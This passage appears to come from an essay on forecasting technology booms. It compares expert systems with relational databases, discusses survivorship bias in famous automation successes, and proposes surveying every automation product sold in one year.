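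Senator points out that database makers such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their ordinary products, so part of expert-system technology survived under another name. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and startups with close ties to universities sold both in the same years. Relational databases became basic equipment for large companies. A forecaster who studied both technologies would be much less confident that a boom in new software ends in a collapse than one who studied only expert systems.

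Successes can be misleading too, because the well-known ones may not be typical. XCON appeared in almost every textbook on expert systems because it worked unusually well. Waymo attracts attention because it survived when several of its rivals didn't. Elevators make a good story about slow acceptance because the operators eventually left, but airline pilots are still in the cockpit even though the autopilot does much of the flying.

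A fairer comparison would list every automation product on sale in a particular year, such as 1985, and track what happened to each one's sales and to the people who checked its work. The list would have to include the payroll programs and stock-control systems that few people now think of as automation.
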